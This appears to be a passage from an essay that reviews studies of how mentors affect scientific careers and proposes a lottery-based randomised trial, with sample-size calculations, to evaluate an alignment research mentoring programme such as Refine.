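Good mentors attract good students, which makes it hard to tell what the mentoring added. Ma and colleagues could not assign students to mentors at random, which they said might harm careers, so they matched mentors who looked the same on eleven measures, including discipline, publications, citations and number of students. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have benefited from its fame, but might have learned whatever skill led to it.

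Students of the future prizewinners were about twice as likely to win prizes. They did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. Mentors who do original work can apparently pass on something useful without passing on a topic. This supports Shimi's emphasis on independence but not his avoidance of established researchers. Future prizewinners may still have attracted students who were better in ways that the eleven measures didn't capture.

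*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far scientists' topics were from their mentors' in more than 500,000 pairs. Citations were highest at a moderate distance. The most successful scientists tended to start in areas that were side interests of their mentors and move to new topics later. Those who kept writing papers with their mentor for many years did worse in chemistry and neuroscience, while those who shared the mentor's other collaborators tended to be cited more.

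This pattern follows partly from the definitions, because a side interest is a topic on which the mentor published relatively little, and a student can more easily outdo the mentor there. The main analysis also covered only people with careers of at least 30 years. It leaves out anyone who tried to be independent early, failed and left science, so early independence may look safer than it is.

A third approach is to have more than one mentor. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined the ideas of their doctoral and postdoctoral supervisors were more likely to succeed. Refine's participants discussed their ideas mainly with one mentor.

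All of these scientists had supervisors for years, so none of the studies tests a newcomer with only a generalist mentor. Citations are also a poor measure of what Shimi wanted, because they count how many people take up a piece of work, and few will at first take up an agenda unlike any other. Xing and colleagues would record such an agenda as excessively distant, even if it later proved correct. Their finding is more useful for building a career than for widening a field, though a researcher usually needs a career to keep working on an odd idea.

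### A test for a programme like Refine

None of the studies above assigned people at random. A programme with more good applicants than places could do so by drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If organisers cannot rank good applicants reliably, they lose little by using a lottery. Kidd objected that MATS mentors insist on choosing their own participants, but a generalist mentor does not need applicants whose projects match a particular research agenda.

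1. All applicants write a short research proposal before any teaching. These would show whether newcomers really do start with the same few ideas, as Wentworth believed.
2. Organisers remove applicants who are clearly unsuitable and draw lots among the rest. Half join the programme. The others get the same stipend for the same period but no mentor or cohort.
3. Two and five years later, everyone describes their current research in a few pages.
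4. Judges from several schools of alignment read the descriptions without names. Organisers decide beforehand what counts as success, such as at least two of seven judges finding an agenda both new and worth funding.

Paying the comparison group isolates what mentoring and the company of other researchers add, as the Chilean school did. It should also keep some of the unlucky applicants in the field. Requiring approval from just two judges leaves room for an agenda that excites only a few people.

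The number of participants depends on how often people would succeed without the programme (*p₁*) and with it (*p₂*). For the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Success without the programme | Success with it | People in each group | Cohorts of five |
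|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 | 6 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 15 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 | 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 87 |

The second row describes a programme that quadruples the success rate, which would be a very large effect. Even then, a test would need a programme group about 15 times the size of Refine's single cohort. If sharing a mentor and a course made results within a cohort correlate at 0.1, the programme group would have to grow from 73 to about 100, or 20 cohorts. The cohorts should have several mentors between them, or the test would measure one mentor's ability.

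A study needs even more people if its judges miss real successes. If they recognised only half, success rates of 5 and 20 per cent would look like 2.5 and 10 per cent, and each group would need about 160 people instead of 73. Removing names from the work helps less in a small field, where a judge may still recognise whose agenda it is.

Stipends for 100 participants and 73 others would come to about $1.6 million at Refine's rate, far less than the $70 million or more that Thomas-Walters estimated funders had already spent on training programmes. Finding enough suitable people would be harder than funding them. If only one applicant in sixteen had all four of the traits Shimi listed in his post-mortem, organisers would need nearly 2,800 applicants, which is more than MATS received for summer 2026. They could lower the standard or spread the lottery over several programmes and years.

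Organisers who are unwilling to admit applicants by lottery could compare those just above and just below an admission cut-off, but they would need many more applicants than a lottery requires. The comparison uses only applicants near the cut-off. If being above it changes participation for only half of them, the measured effect halves and the number needed quadruples.

The five-year wait is the hardest part to shorten, because a test that stopped at two years could favour the wrong kind of training. In the data of Ma and colleagues, students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the matched students for about ten years after graduating, with 28 citations a year against 37, before overtaking them.
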